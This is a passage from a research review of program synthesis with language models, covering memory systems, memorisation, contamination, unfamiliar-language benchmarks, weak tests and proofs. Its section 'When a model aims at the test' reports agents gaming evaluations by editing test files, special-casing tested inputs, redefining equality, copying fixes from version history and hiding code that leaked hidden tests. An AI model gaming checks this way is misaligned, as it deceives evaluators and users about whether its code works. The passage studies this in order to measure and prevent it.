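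A memory system can also keep information but make it harder to find, by splitting one fact across several notes, burying it in a long profile or rewording it so that it no longer resembles the question. When He and colleagues gave the models the correct notes directly, some memory systems did almost as well as with the original text. The same systems had done much worse when they had to find the notes themselves, so their problem was mainly retrieval.

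A simple remedy is to keep the original records and search them together with the notes. On one test of long conversations, this raised the accuracy of SimpleMem, a memory system, from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.4% that plain retrieval achieved with two rounds of searching. Coding agents may not gain as much, but storing the originals takes few resources and makes it possible to correct a bad summary.

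### What a fair test of memory needs

As in the comparison of sampling with evolution, systems with and without memory need equal compute, not just equal attempts. The total should include the compute used to collect experience, write and revise the notes, and read them in longer prompts. Kim and colleagues compared pass@3 with and without memory, which gives both systems three attempts but leaves out the compute used to build the memory. If a memory will serve thousands of later tasks, it is reasonable to spread that compute over all of them, as long as the researchers state how many tasks they assume.

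With equal compute, a system without memory can make many more attempts. On BigCodeBench, one task with plain retrieval uses as many tokens as about eight attempts without memory, and one task with G-Memory uses as many as about 100. Isabelle can check whether a proof is correct, so a proof problem is solved if any attempt succeeds. For ordinary code without complete tests, the system might have to choose among its attempts by vote, and memory could then be a better use of the same compute.

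A test also needs plain retrieval of past attempts as a baseline, because a gain from ReasoningBank or G-Memory could come simply from seeing similar tasks again. The baseline needs a good search method and access to a comparable amount of the record. In conversational tests with such a baseline, the memory systems that He and colleagues examined scored below two rounds of plain retrieval in 90 of 99 comparisons.

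Finally, researchers should count how often material from one problem helps to solve another, because a system can write a lemma for one problem and use it only there. For functions and lemmas, they can search later solutions for the same name or code, then look for adapted versions. Written advice leaves no such trace, so they have to remove it and see whether results get worse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a similar test on lemmas by giving each problem its own library. On 12 problems, LEGO-Prover then solved only one fewer than it had with a shared library. To test general insights, researchers could also replace the agent's own insights with one fixed page of good coding advice for every task. If the agent did equally well with that page, it would not need a memory of its own past work.

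A system can reuse earlier work only when that work applies to later tasks, so low reuse on a varied set of competition problems may reflect the problems as much as the system. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose building a test set from a known library, so that researchers know in advance which functions a system should find and which problems those functions should help solve.

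## Do language models write new programs or recall old ones?

When DreamCoder or LEGO-Prover reuses earlier work, researchers can find the stored function or lemma in the new solution. A language model also reuses old programs on new problems, but they are spread across its weights, where nobody can look them up. Its training data may include much of the world's public code, and most developers do not publish that data. A correct function from the model may therefore be either new or recalled from training.

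Access to the training data would not always show whether a model had recalled a piece of code or written it anew, because many short pieces of code have only a few sensible forms. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) checked 20 snippets from each of several public repositories for signs that language models had been trained on them. Even the cleanest repositories had a contamination rate of 10%, or two snippets in 20, which *DevOps-Gym* attributes to standard configurations and common ways of calling libraries. A model could produce such snippets without having been trained on those repositories.

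### From copying to general patterns

In verbatim copying, the model reproduces the text of a training program, perhaps with trivial changes. This is the easiest kind of reuse to detect. Such copying was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

In functional memorisation, the model writes different code that does the same thing as a particular training program. It may rename the variables, replace a table with a chain of if-statements or reorder the steps, so comparing the texts will usually miss the match.

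Models also reuse general patterns, such as going through a list while keeping a running total. These patterns occur in so many programs that no single program matters as a source. Human programmers also spend much of their work reusing them.

A generated function counts as functional memorisation, rather than the product of general patterns, if the model would not have written it without one particular program in its training data.

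### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Retraining a large model without one program is too expensive. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) approximates this using open models with published training data and intermediate versions. It compares a target model that has trained on a certain collection of functions with a reference model, which is a version from before that stage of training. Both models receive a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a little of the preceding code, then write the rest.

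A coding agent designs about ten inputs, runs the original function x and a model's version y on them, and calculates

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ 1[Exec(x, I_k) = Exec(y, I_k)].

S is the share of the N inputs I_k on which the two functions behave identically, including any errors they raise and files they write. A function counts as functionally memorised if S is at least 0.8 for the target and below 0.8 for the reference. The target's text must also differ from the original, scoring below 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short token sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

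In one Java example, the models were given some standard test imports, a class called Line and the signature Tickets(int[] peopleInLine), with no mention of a price. The target model, OLMo-3-32B, wrote a function in which each ticket costs $25, customers pay with $25, $50 or $100 bills, and the seller must be able to give everyone the right change. The training function used the same rule. The two functions' code was quite different, with a BLEU score of 0.05, but they behaved identically on all 11 inputs. The reference model's function counted how often the numbers in the list reached a new maximum, and it matched the training function on one input.

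Meeus and colleagues found functional memorisation in 1.0–3.4% of functions for OLMo-3-32B, depending on the programming language and dataset, and in 0.7–2.8% for a 7-billion-parameter version. For two models from 2023, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, the figures were 0.3–0.5%. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that text comparison flagged did not behave like the original.

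These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected functions with specific logic, such as business rules, and prompted the models with the code that preceded each function in the training data.

The comparison is also imperfect because the target model had more training of every kind and may simply be better at programming. That could explain one example, where the target wrote a correct rate limiter, a standard component that restricts how often a program accepts requests, and the reference got the logic wrong. But it can't explain how the target reproduced a table of sales commissions for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, because a model can't work out from programming skill that the lowest rate in Plovdiv is 5.5%. The comparison misses some memorisation too, because the reference model had already seen some of the functions.

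A model may remember what a function does but not its text because its training data contained many differently worded versions. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced only in behaviour averaged 83 near-duplicates in meaning but less than one in wording, compared with 14 in meaning for functions it did not reproduce. The ticket function looks like an answer to a programming exercise, so many people may have published their own versions. A rule learned from dozens of versions is close to a general pattern, but recalling it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a rule that nobody had published.

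### Rewording the task

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the memorisation advantage, the difference between a model's performance on examples it has seen and on similar ones it has not. Their method needs neither the training data nor an earlier version of the model. They hypothesise that performance on a memorised task collapses after a small change in wording, while performance on a task the model understands declines gradually.

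They altered each task in five steps, by paraphrasing the description further or renaming more of the variables, and collected three answers at every step. If P_k is the average performance after step k, their sensitivity score is

max_k (P_k − P_(k+1)),

the largest fall from one step to the next. In an invented example, a model that scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.35, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.30 has a sensitivity of 0.53. One that scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 has a sensitivity of only 0.10, although it loses nearly as much overall.

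The study tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024, so its results are dated. Across 19 benchmarks, the clearest sign of possible memorisation was StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Most models stayed below 0.4 on code generation. Memorisation is a plausible explanation because StarCoder's training data included APPS. However, the data also included CodeContests, another collection, where its sensitivity was much lower, so the method does not reliably detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training.

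Sensitivity was low on two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data. It was 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, which contains bugs from real Java projects, against 0.5–0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security patches. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from this material. Another possible explanation they give is that a model that has seen many copies of an example may tolerate small changes to it without being able to handle larger ones.

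A high sensitivity score is also ambiguous, since a model may fail on a reworded task because it never had the knowledge to solve it reliably. By the formula, a model that does equally badly on every version scores zero. The method can point to possible memorisation of a benchmark, but a low score is not enough to rule it out.

### Problems published after the training cutoff

A more direct approach is to test models on problems written after their training data was collected. LiveCodeBench records when each of its contest problems was published, so researchers can test a model only on those published after its training cutoff, the date its data ends. Many of the problems come from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder successor, with problems mainly from top-level contests.

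*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) tests a new model on 454 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, a set known as version 6, and on 333 LiveCodeBench Pro problems from January to July 2025. The LiveCodeBench Pro test covers only easy and medium problems.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.7% on version 6, GPT-5.4 84.1% and Kimi K2.5 83.9%, according to figures collected in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). All three models came out in early 2026, more than half a year after the newest of these problems, so the problems and published solutions may have been in their training data. A time split has to move forward with every new model, because a score on older problems is weak evidence that the model can solve new ones.

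Even with a correctly chosen window, a drop in score can have more than one explanation. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems from before its cutoff and 60% of later ones. It may have memorised some of the earlier solutions, or the later problems may be harder. A second model whose training data covers both periods can help separate these explanations. If its score also drops by 20 points, the later problems are probably harder.

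A newly written problem can have a solution that was already in a model's training data. For example, a contest next month might ask whether a baker who sells $20 cakes can give every customer change. The problem would pass any check on its publication date, but a model could solve it by recalling the ticket function and changing the numbers.

### Code that was never public

Testing models on private code avoids the problem of published solutions, unless that code has reached the training data some other way. Meeus and colleagues note that model developers increasingly train on their users' coding sessions, which can contain private code.

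Independent researchers can't easily check a test on a private codebase, because publishing the code would end its privacy. Recent benchmarks therefore tend to keep only part of their material private. *CodeGolf Bench* (2026) asks for the shortest possible programs in 60 languages and compares them with human solutions that stay private unless their writers release them. *TensorBench* (2026) lists private held-out tasks as one response to contamination. Its own tasks accept any change that passes the tests, which makes memorising one reference solution less useful. Successful solutions can still enter later training data, however.

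*PolyCodeEval* (October 2026) uses public repositories, with rewritten task descriptions and the original code removed. It warns that memorisation remains possible, that its scores are not contamination-free estimates of generalisation, and that they may not carry over to private software. None of these three benchmarks compares matched public and private codebases, so they do not show how much a score on public code overstates a model's performance on a company's private code.

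An agent with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran five combinations of model and agent software on tasks taken from public repositories, with and without network access. With access, four of them retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than they did without access. Retrieving code may be fine for a programmer's purposes, but the resulting score is not evidence that the agent could have written the code itself.

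Private code is an imperfect test of whether a model can write new programs. Much of it follows the same patterns as public code or was copied from it. A company's code may also use internal libraries that were not in the model's training data, so a low score may only reflect missing information about how to call them.

### Changed rules and unfamiliar languages

Researchers can also change what counts as a solution to a familiar problem. Singhal and colleagues' altered primality test, for example, lowered the model's accuracy, but such a small change leaves most of the textbook program usable.

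Switching to a rare programming language makes the whole text of the solution unfamiliar. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 short problems and five deliberately strange languages. One is Brainfuck, or BF, which Abolafia and colleagues used. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play, and Unlambda programs consist entirely of functions. GitHub, the largest host of public code, lists about 685,000 repositories tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare.

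The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's full documentation in the prompt. Three worked examples added only 0.8 points on average, and eight attempts per problem helped little. Sharma and Chopra's best result came from GPT-5.4 when it could revise its Befunge-98 programs up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output.

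Three months later, Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems to coding agents. The agents could edit files, run programs locally as often as they liked, and submit up to three solutions per problem to hidden tests. They worked through the 80 problems in one session, so they could reuse code from earlier problems. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table compares the percentage of problems the agent solved with the best result from any of the five prompting methods in *EsoLang-Bench*.

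| Language | GPT-5.4, prompting | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompting | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% as an agent and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, so current models can do better than the low scores from prompting. Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3%, although its LiveCodeBench score was almost the same as GPT-5.4's. The two ran in different agent software, but this probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were similar when Sharma and colleagues ran it in the software Kimi K2.5 had used.

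The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. This technique is called metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 bytes, which passed. In the generator, the agent could name memory cells and reuse functions for arithmetic instead of tracking every position in a long string of symbols.

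The two strongest agents solved 64 and 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with Python generators, but only 27 and 29 when Sharma and colleagues banned generators. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the agents needed a familiar language to build on, not Python specifically.

### Missing knowledge or failed reasoning

A model that solves a problem in Python but not in Whitespace evidently knows a method for solving it, and may fail because it doesn't know Whitespace well enough. Sharma and Chopra's error analysis of GPT-5.4 fits this explanation. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its programs were invalid and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% were invalid, and more programs ran but gave the wrong output. These wrong outputs are harder to classify, because the model often had the right general method but lost its position in memory or sent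 execution in the wrong direction on Befunge-98's grid.

*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar split in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks that depend on FORM's own idioms. But GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of 32 self-contained tasks that were closer to ordinary symbolic programming. The models seem to have lacked specific knowledge of FORM more than the ability to solve such problems.

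The result also casts doubt on the same work's claim that FORM is a "true zero-shot language" for these models. GLM-5.3 could hardly have guessed FORM's syntax, so it must have seen some FORM code in training. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) is more cautious about two young languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Some of the models it tested have published lists of supported languages that omit both, but their full training data is not public, so the absence of Gleam and MoonBit code can't be verified.

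If missing knowledge is the problem, models should do better when they can learn the language. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested this with Cangjie, a newer general-purpose language. An agent that could explore the documentation and check its code by running it did better than models fine-tuned on Cangjie or given retrieved extracts from the documentation. The tasks were designed to separate the difficulty of learning the language from that of finding an algorithm.

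But missing knowledge does not explain why some agents recover and others do not. With more interpreter runs, Opus 4.6 solved more problems, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero on Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues then gave weaker agents written advice based mainly on Opus's approach, but it barely helped. A small library of helper functions for building generators, with no solutions to the problems, helped much more. On Brainfuck, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently solve most of the problems once they had the tools, while Haiku could make little use of them.

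### Programs that no public solution could have supplied

The 24,500-byte program that Opus 4.6 generated is very unlikely to be in its training data. Sharma and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that current agents can write programs they have not seen. The results are weaker evidence that agents can devise new algorithms, because the problems ask for familiar operations such as sorting numbers or finding a greatest common divisor. Some of the public Brainfuck repositories may also contain generators, so the models may have seen that technique before.

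Evidence that language models write new algorithms has to come from problems with no known solution. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices that improved on the best one it could have learned from, and to get its results on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to work out unfamiliar rules as it acted. Both systems relied on many steps of trial and feedback, so neither result shows that a model could have produced the answer in one attempt. But AlphaEvolve can't have recalled its method, because there was no such method to recall.

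## Does passing the tests show that a program is right?

Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's matrix method by multiplying out the algebra, and that check covers every pair of matrices. Most generated programs come only with tests, which cover only the inputs somebody chose. A wrong program can pass these tests, and a correct one can fail if they require something missing from the task description. Both errors matter more when a system generates many candidates and keeps one that passes.

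### How search magnifies a weak test

Suppose 2% of a model's candidates are correct, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 candidates, 20 are correct and 980 are wrong. The tests accept all 20 correct programs and 49 wrong ones, so 20 of the 69 accepted programs, or 29%, are correct. If the tests accept only 0.5% of the wrong programs, they accept about five, and the share of accepted programs that are correct rises to 80%.

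For the general case, let r be the share of candidates that are correct, c the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and f the share of wrong programs that they accept. Then a share cr of all candidates is correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − r) is wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(correct | accepted) = cr / (cr + f(1 − r)).

The same tests can therefore be good enough for one model and poor for another. If the tests accept 5% of incorrect programs (f = 5%) and every correct one (c = 1), 95% of the accepted programs are correct for a model that is right half the time, but only 29% are for a model that is right once in 50 attempts. The 29% falls to 17% if the tests also reject half of the correct programs.

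Sampling until something passes does not improve these odds. The chances of generating an accepted correct program and an accepted wrong one stay the same on every attempt, so the first program to pass is still correct only 29% of the time. Within 100 attempts, the system has a 99.9% chance of accepting a program, but only an 87% chance of generating a correct one (the model's pass@100).

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these quantities on HumanEval in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted programs that passed the benchmark's original tests, then judged those programs with the much larger test set from EvalPlus, a 2023 project. EvalPlus used a language model to generate new inputs, mutated them to get more, discarded the invalid ones and took the expected outputs from a reference solution, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*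 (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

A quarter of the wrong programs that Llama-3.1-8B wrote passed the original tests. Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of the problems as easy for this model and the rest as hard. The model solved the easy problems in 87% of attempts and the hard ones in 13%. With these rates, the formula gives a program that passes the tests a 96% chance of being correct on an easy problem and a 37% chance on a hard one.

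Each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. The tests reject about 10% of the attempts at easy problems and 65% of those at hard ones, so after two rejections the problem is almost certainly hard. By this calculation, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one accepted on the third is correct only 42% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is not worth making, even if it took no computation. In experiments where the harm was four times the benefit, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

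This also limits how much a weak model can gain from more attempts. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model cannot catch up with any number of attempts. Weaker models were more likely to write wrong programs that passed, so several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. All these models are now old, and stronger ones start with a higher r. But developers also give stronger models harder problems, where r is low again.

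### What stronger tests and maintainers find

Some of the wrong programs in these experiments look reasonable. One HumanEval task is to sort number words, such as "three one five". Code Llama 7B wrote a program that goes through the words from zero to nine and keeps those that occur in the input. The program passed the original tests but drops repeated words, so "three one three" becomes "one three".

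Larger projects leave more room for such mistakes. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the code and the bug report, then writes a patch (a change to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen, mostly from the change that originally fixed the bug. Some tests must fail before the patch and pass after it, and others must pass both times, to check that the patch broke nothing. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that engineers screened for faults.

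*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark runs only some of the developers' tests, and running all of them showed that 68 patches were wrong. PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which a patch behaves differently from the developers' own fix, found differences in 260 patches. The developers' full tests had missed 215 of these.

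A difference is not always an error, because a bug report can be consistent with several behaviours. When the researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be from 29% to 95%.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the existing tests by adding tests for code that was never reached, then generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. However, according to Wu and colleagues, an inspection before the main experiment found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests, but similar ones may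 remain, so the 19.78% could include some correct patches.

The people who maintain a project apply a different standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means adding it to the project. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to merge them, without knowing who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect differences in taste. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

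Their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to fix the reported problem, so the result does not mean that half the patches were wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing.

An agent working on a new bug usually has no test for it and has to write one. Wu and colleagues report an experiment on 449 tasks in which patches had to pass tests written by a language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed these tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its patches against the generated tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of these failed the hidden ones. Revision therefore added 22 patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests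 rose by only eight. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with 58 of 176 failing the hidden tests before revision and 71 of 198 afterwards.

Model-written tests can also be too strict. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, filtering patches with such tests raised the share of successful ones to 47.8% but discarded four fifths of the successful patches.

### Tests that reject correct programs

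OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the tasks, they found faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible even for a capable solver.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task never mentions, so a solution without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things the description left out. One description covers a missing root in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three problems at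 once and the tests cover all three.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks, about 82 of the 500, already make up 16% of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

The same audit looked for signs that models had been trained on the benchmark. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one require a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning included the possibility that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. A model that has memorised the fix can easily pass a test that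 is unfair to someone who has only the bug report, so a high score on such tasks partly measures memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews of the benchmark. One, by AI agents with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the other, by engineers, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

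Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Weak tests probably explain some of those points.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check, from each task's description and tests alone, whether the tests would reject some reasonable fix. Both models flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of the public Pro tasks. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

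One flagged task concerns a Django date widget that crashes when somebody enters a very large year. The only behaviour requested in the bug report is that the widget should not crash, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the widget does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and graded 2,186 failed patches again. Of these, 61% passed, which would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each agent's total. These figures are probably too high, because loosening a test also lets wrong patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 bug reports and found an acceptable patch for only one of the reports. Their sample was small, though, and a patch can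 fix a bug without being good enough to merge.

A benchmark that wrongly passes 50 patches and wrongly fails 50 others has the right total number of passes, but it can still rank agents in the wrong order, and training on its results would reward 50 wrong programs.

### When a model aims at the test

A model can also pass some SWE-bench Pro tasks by finding the fix in the project's version history, which is included with its files and sometimes contains the later change that fixed the bug. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks for this kind of behaviour. They counted a violation only if the record of the attempt showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this affected its grade. They put passes that were undeserved for other reasons, such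 as weak tests, in a separate category.

On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found violations in 36 of the 49 tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5 (73%) and 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol (68%). For the next models, they found violations in 4 of 36 tasks for Claude Fable 5.1 (11%) and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. They counted a task if any successful attempt at it contained a violation. The newer models may behave better, but the models did not all have the same access to the project history and the internet, so the difference could also come from how much opportunity each had to commit violations.

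*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing tests so that they contradict the instructions, which gives every model the same opportunity to cheat. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test might expect 5. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so an honest agent scores 0% and every pass is a violation of the instructions.

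GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the altered LiveCodeBench problems, where each solution is a single short program. Some models edited the test files. Others wrote code that returned the wrong value required by the test for one specific input, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true. One trick was to count the calls to a function and return a different value on the second call.

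On LiveCodeBench problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. On SWE-bench, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let it hand a faulty task to a person. These models are a year old, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment shows that a model's cheating rate depends on its prompt and tools.

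Cheating can make a capability impossible to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

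| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR's usual method gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated avoids assuming that it could not, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

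Deliberately exploiting the tests earns a reward in training, just as MAPO's spurious programs did. But the policy that answered "two times two" with 2 + 2 found that program by chance, while an agent that writes a special case for a tested input has used the test to design its program.

A search can also benefit by accident from a badly built checker. Wu and colleagues mention an old experiment in repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the patched PHP interpreter helped judge the tests, so a faulty patch could affect its own test results.

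The remedies for the two problems only partly overlap. New inputs expose a program that fits by accident, as they did when Pasupat and Liang altered their tables, and they also expose a special case written for one test. They don't expose an agent that has copied the developers' fix, because the copied patch passes every test the real fix passes. Evaluators need a record of how the agent worked to detect the copying, and a sealed environment to prevent it. Sealing an environment is hard. In one case, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used, but the same answer could still be reached by another.

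Exploitation also undermines the calculation with r and f, which treats f as a fixed property of the tests. A capable agent that looks for weaknesses in the tests can raise f far above the rate for ordinary mistakes.

### What a proof adds

Formal verification replaces the tests with a proof about every possible input. One example is a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers a and b. Its specification is that, for all a and b, the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The program returns a if a ≥ b, and b otherwise.

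The proof has one case for each branch. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which equals a, is at least a, and is at least b because this case assumes it. If a < b, the result is b, and the same argument works with a and b swapped. A proof checker, such as Isabelle or Lean, then checks each step. A language model can write both the program and the proof, because the check does not require trusting the writer.

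Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. This makes f equal to 0 in the formula, so an accepted program is certain to be correct however small r is, and the limit on resampling disappears. A correct program may still fail the check because the model cannot find a proof for it, but the only consequence is that more attempts are needed.

However, "correct" here means that the program meets the specification, which may leave out part of what the user wants. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The proof of this takes one line, and any checker will accept it. The next table adds requirements one at a time and shows a wrong program that still meets all of them.

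| The specification requires | A wrong program that satisfies it | Output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ascending order | return an empty list | empty |
| also the same length as the input | return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| also no values that are absent from the input | repeat the smallest value | 1, 1, 1 |
| also every value in the input at least once | sort the distinct values, then fill up with the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
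| also each value exactly as often as in the input | none | 1, 3, 3 |

Code Llama's program for sorting number words turned "three one three" into "one three". It could still be proved correct against a specification that asked only for ascending order and the same set of values. Both the tests and that specification would have missed the fault because neither covers repeated words.

Search makes a weak specification more dangerous, just as it does weak tests. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. That program is shorter than a real sorting program and far easier to prove correct, so a system that tries many candidates is likely to find it first. If the model also writes the specification, it can make the proof easy by requiring little of the program.

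Benchmarks for verified code differ in what the model must write. *Verina* (2025) has 189 tasks in Lean and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. In its first results, the best model wrote correct code for about 61% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51%, but completed fewer than 4% of the proofs in a single attempt. *CLEVER* (2025) compares the model's specification with a hidden one and also requires a program with a proof that it is correct. The systems tested completed almost none of its 161 problems from start to finish.

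Success is more common when people supply the specification. On the vericoding benchmark, also from 2025, models produced verified programs for 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of it to be written out. The three sets of tasks also differ, so the gaps between these rates don't reflect the languages alone. All these results come from models at least a year old, and current ones probably do better.

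Even a better prover can only check a program against requirements that someone has specified. The bug report about Django's date widget does not state what the widget should return for an impossibly large year. A proof could establish that a patch never crashes on any input, which is more than the benchmark's tests can show, but it could not settle whether "0-0-0" is the right answer until someone specified the correct output.

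## What happens when generated code runs without human review?

Benchmarks test programs before anyone depends on them, but in everyday use, generated code often runs before a person reads it, if anyone reads it at all. Where the code runs then determines which safeguards can still stop a mistake.

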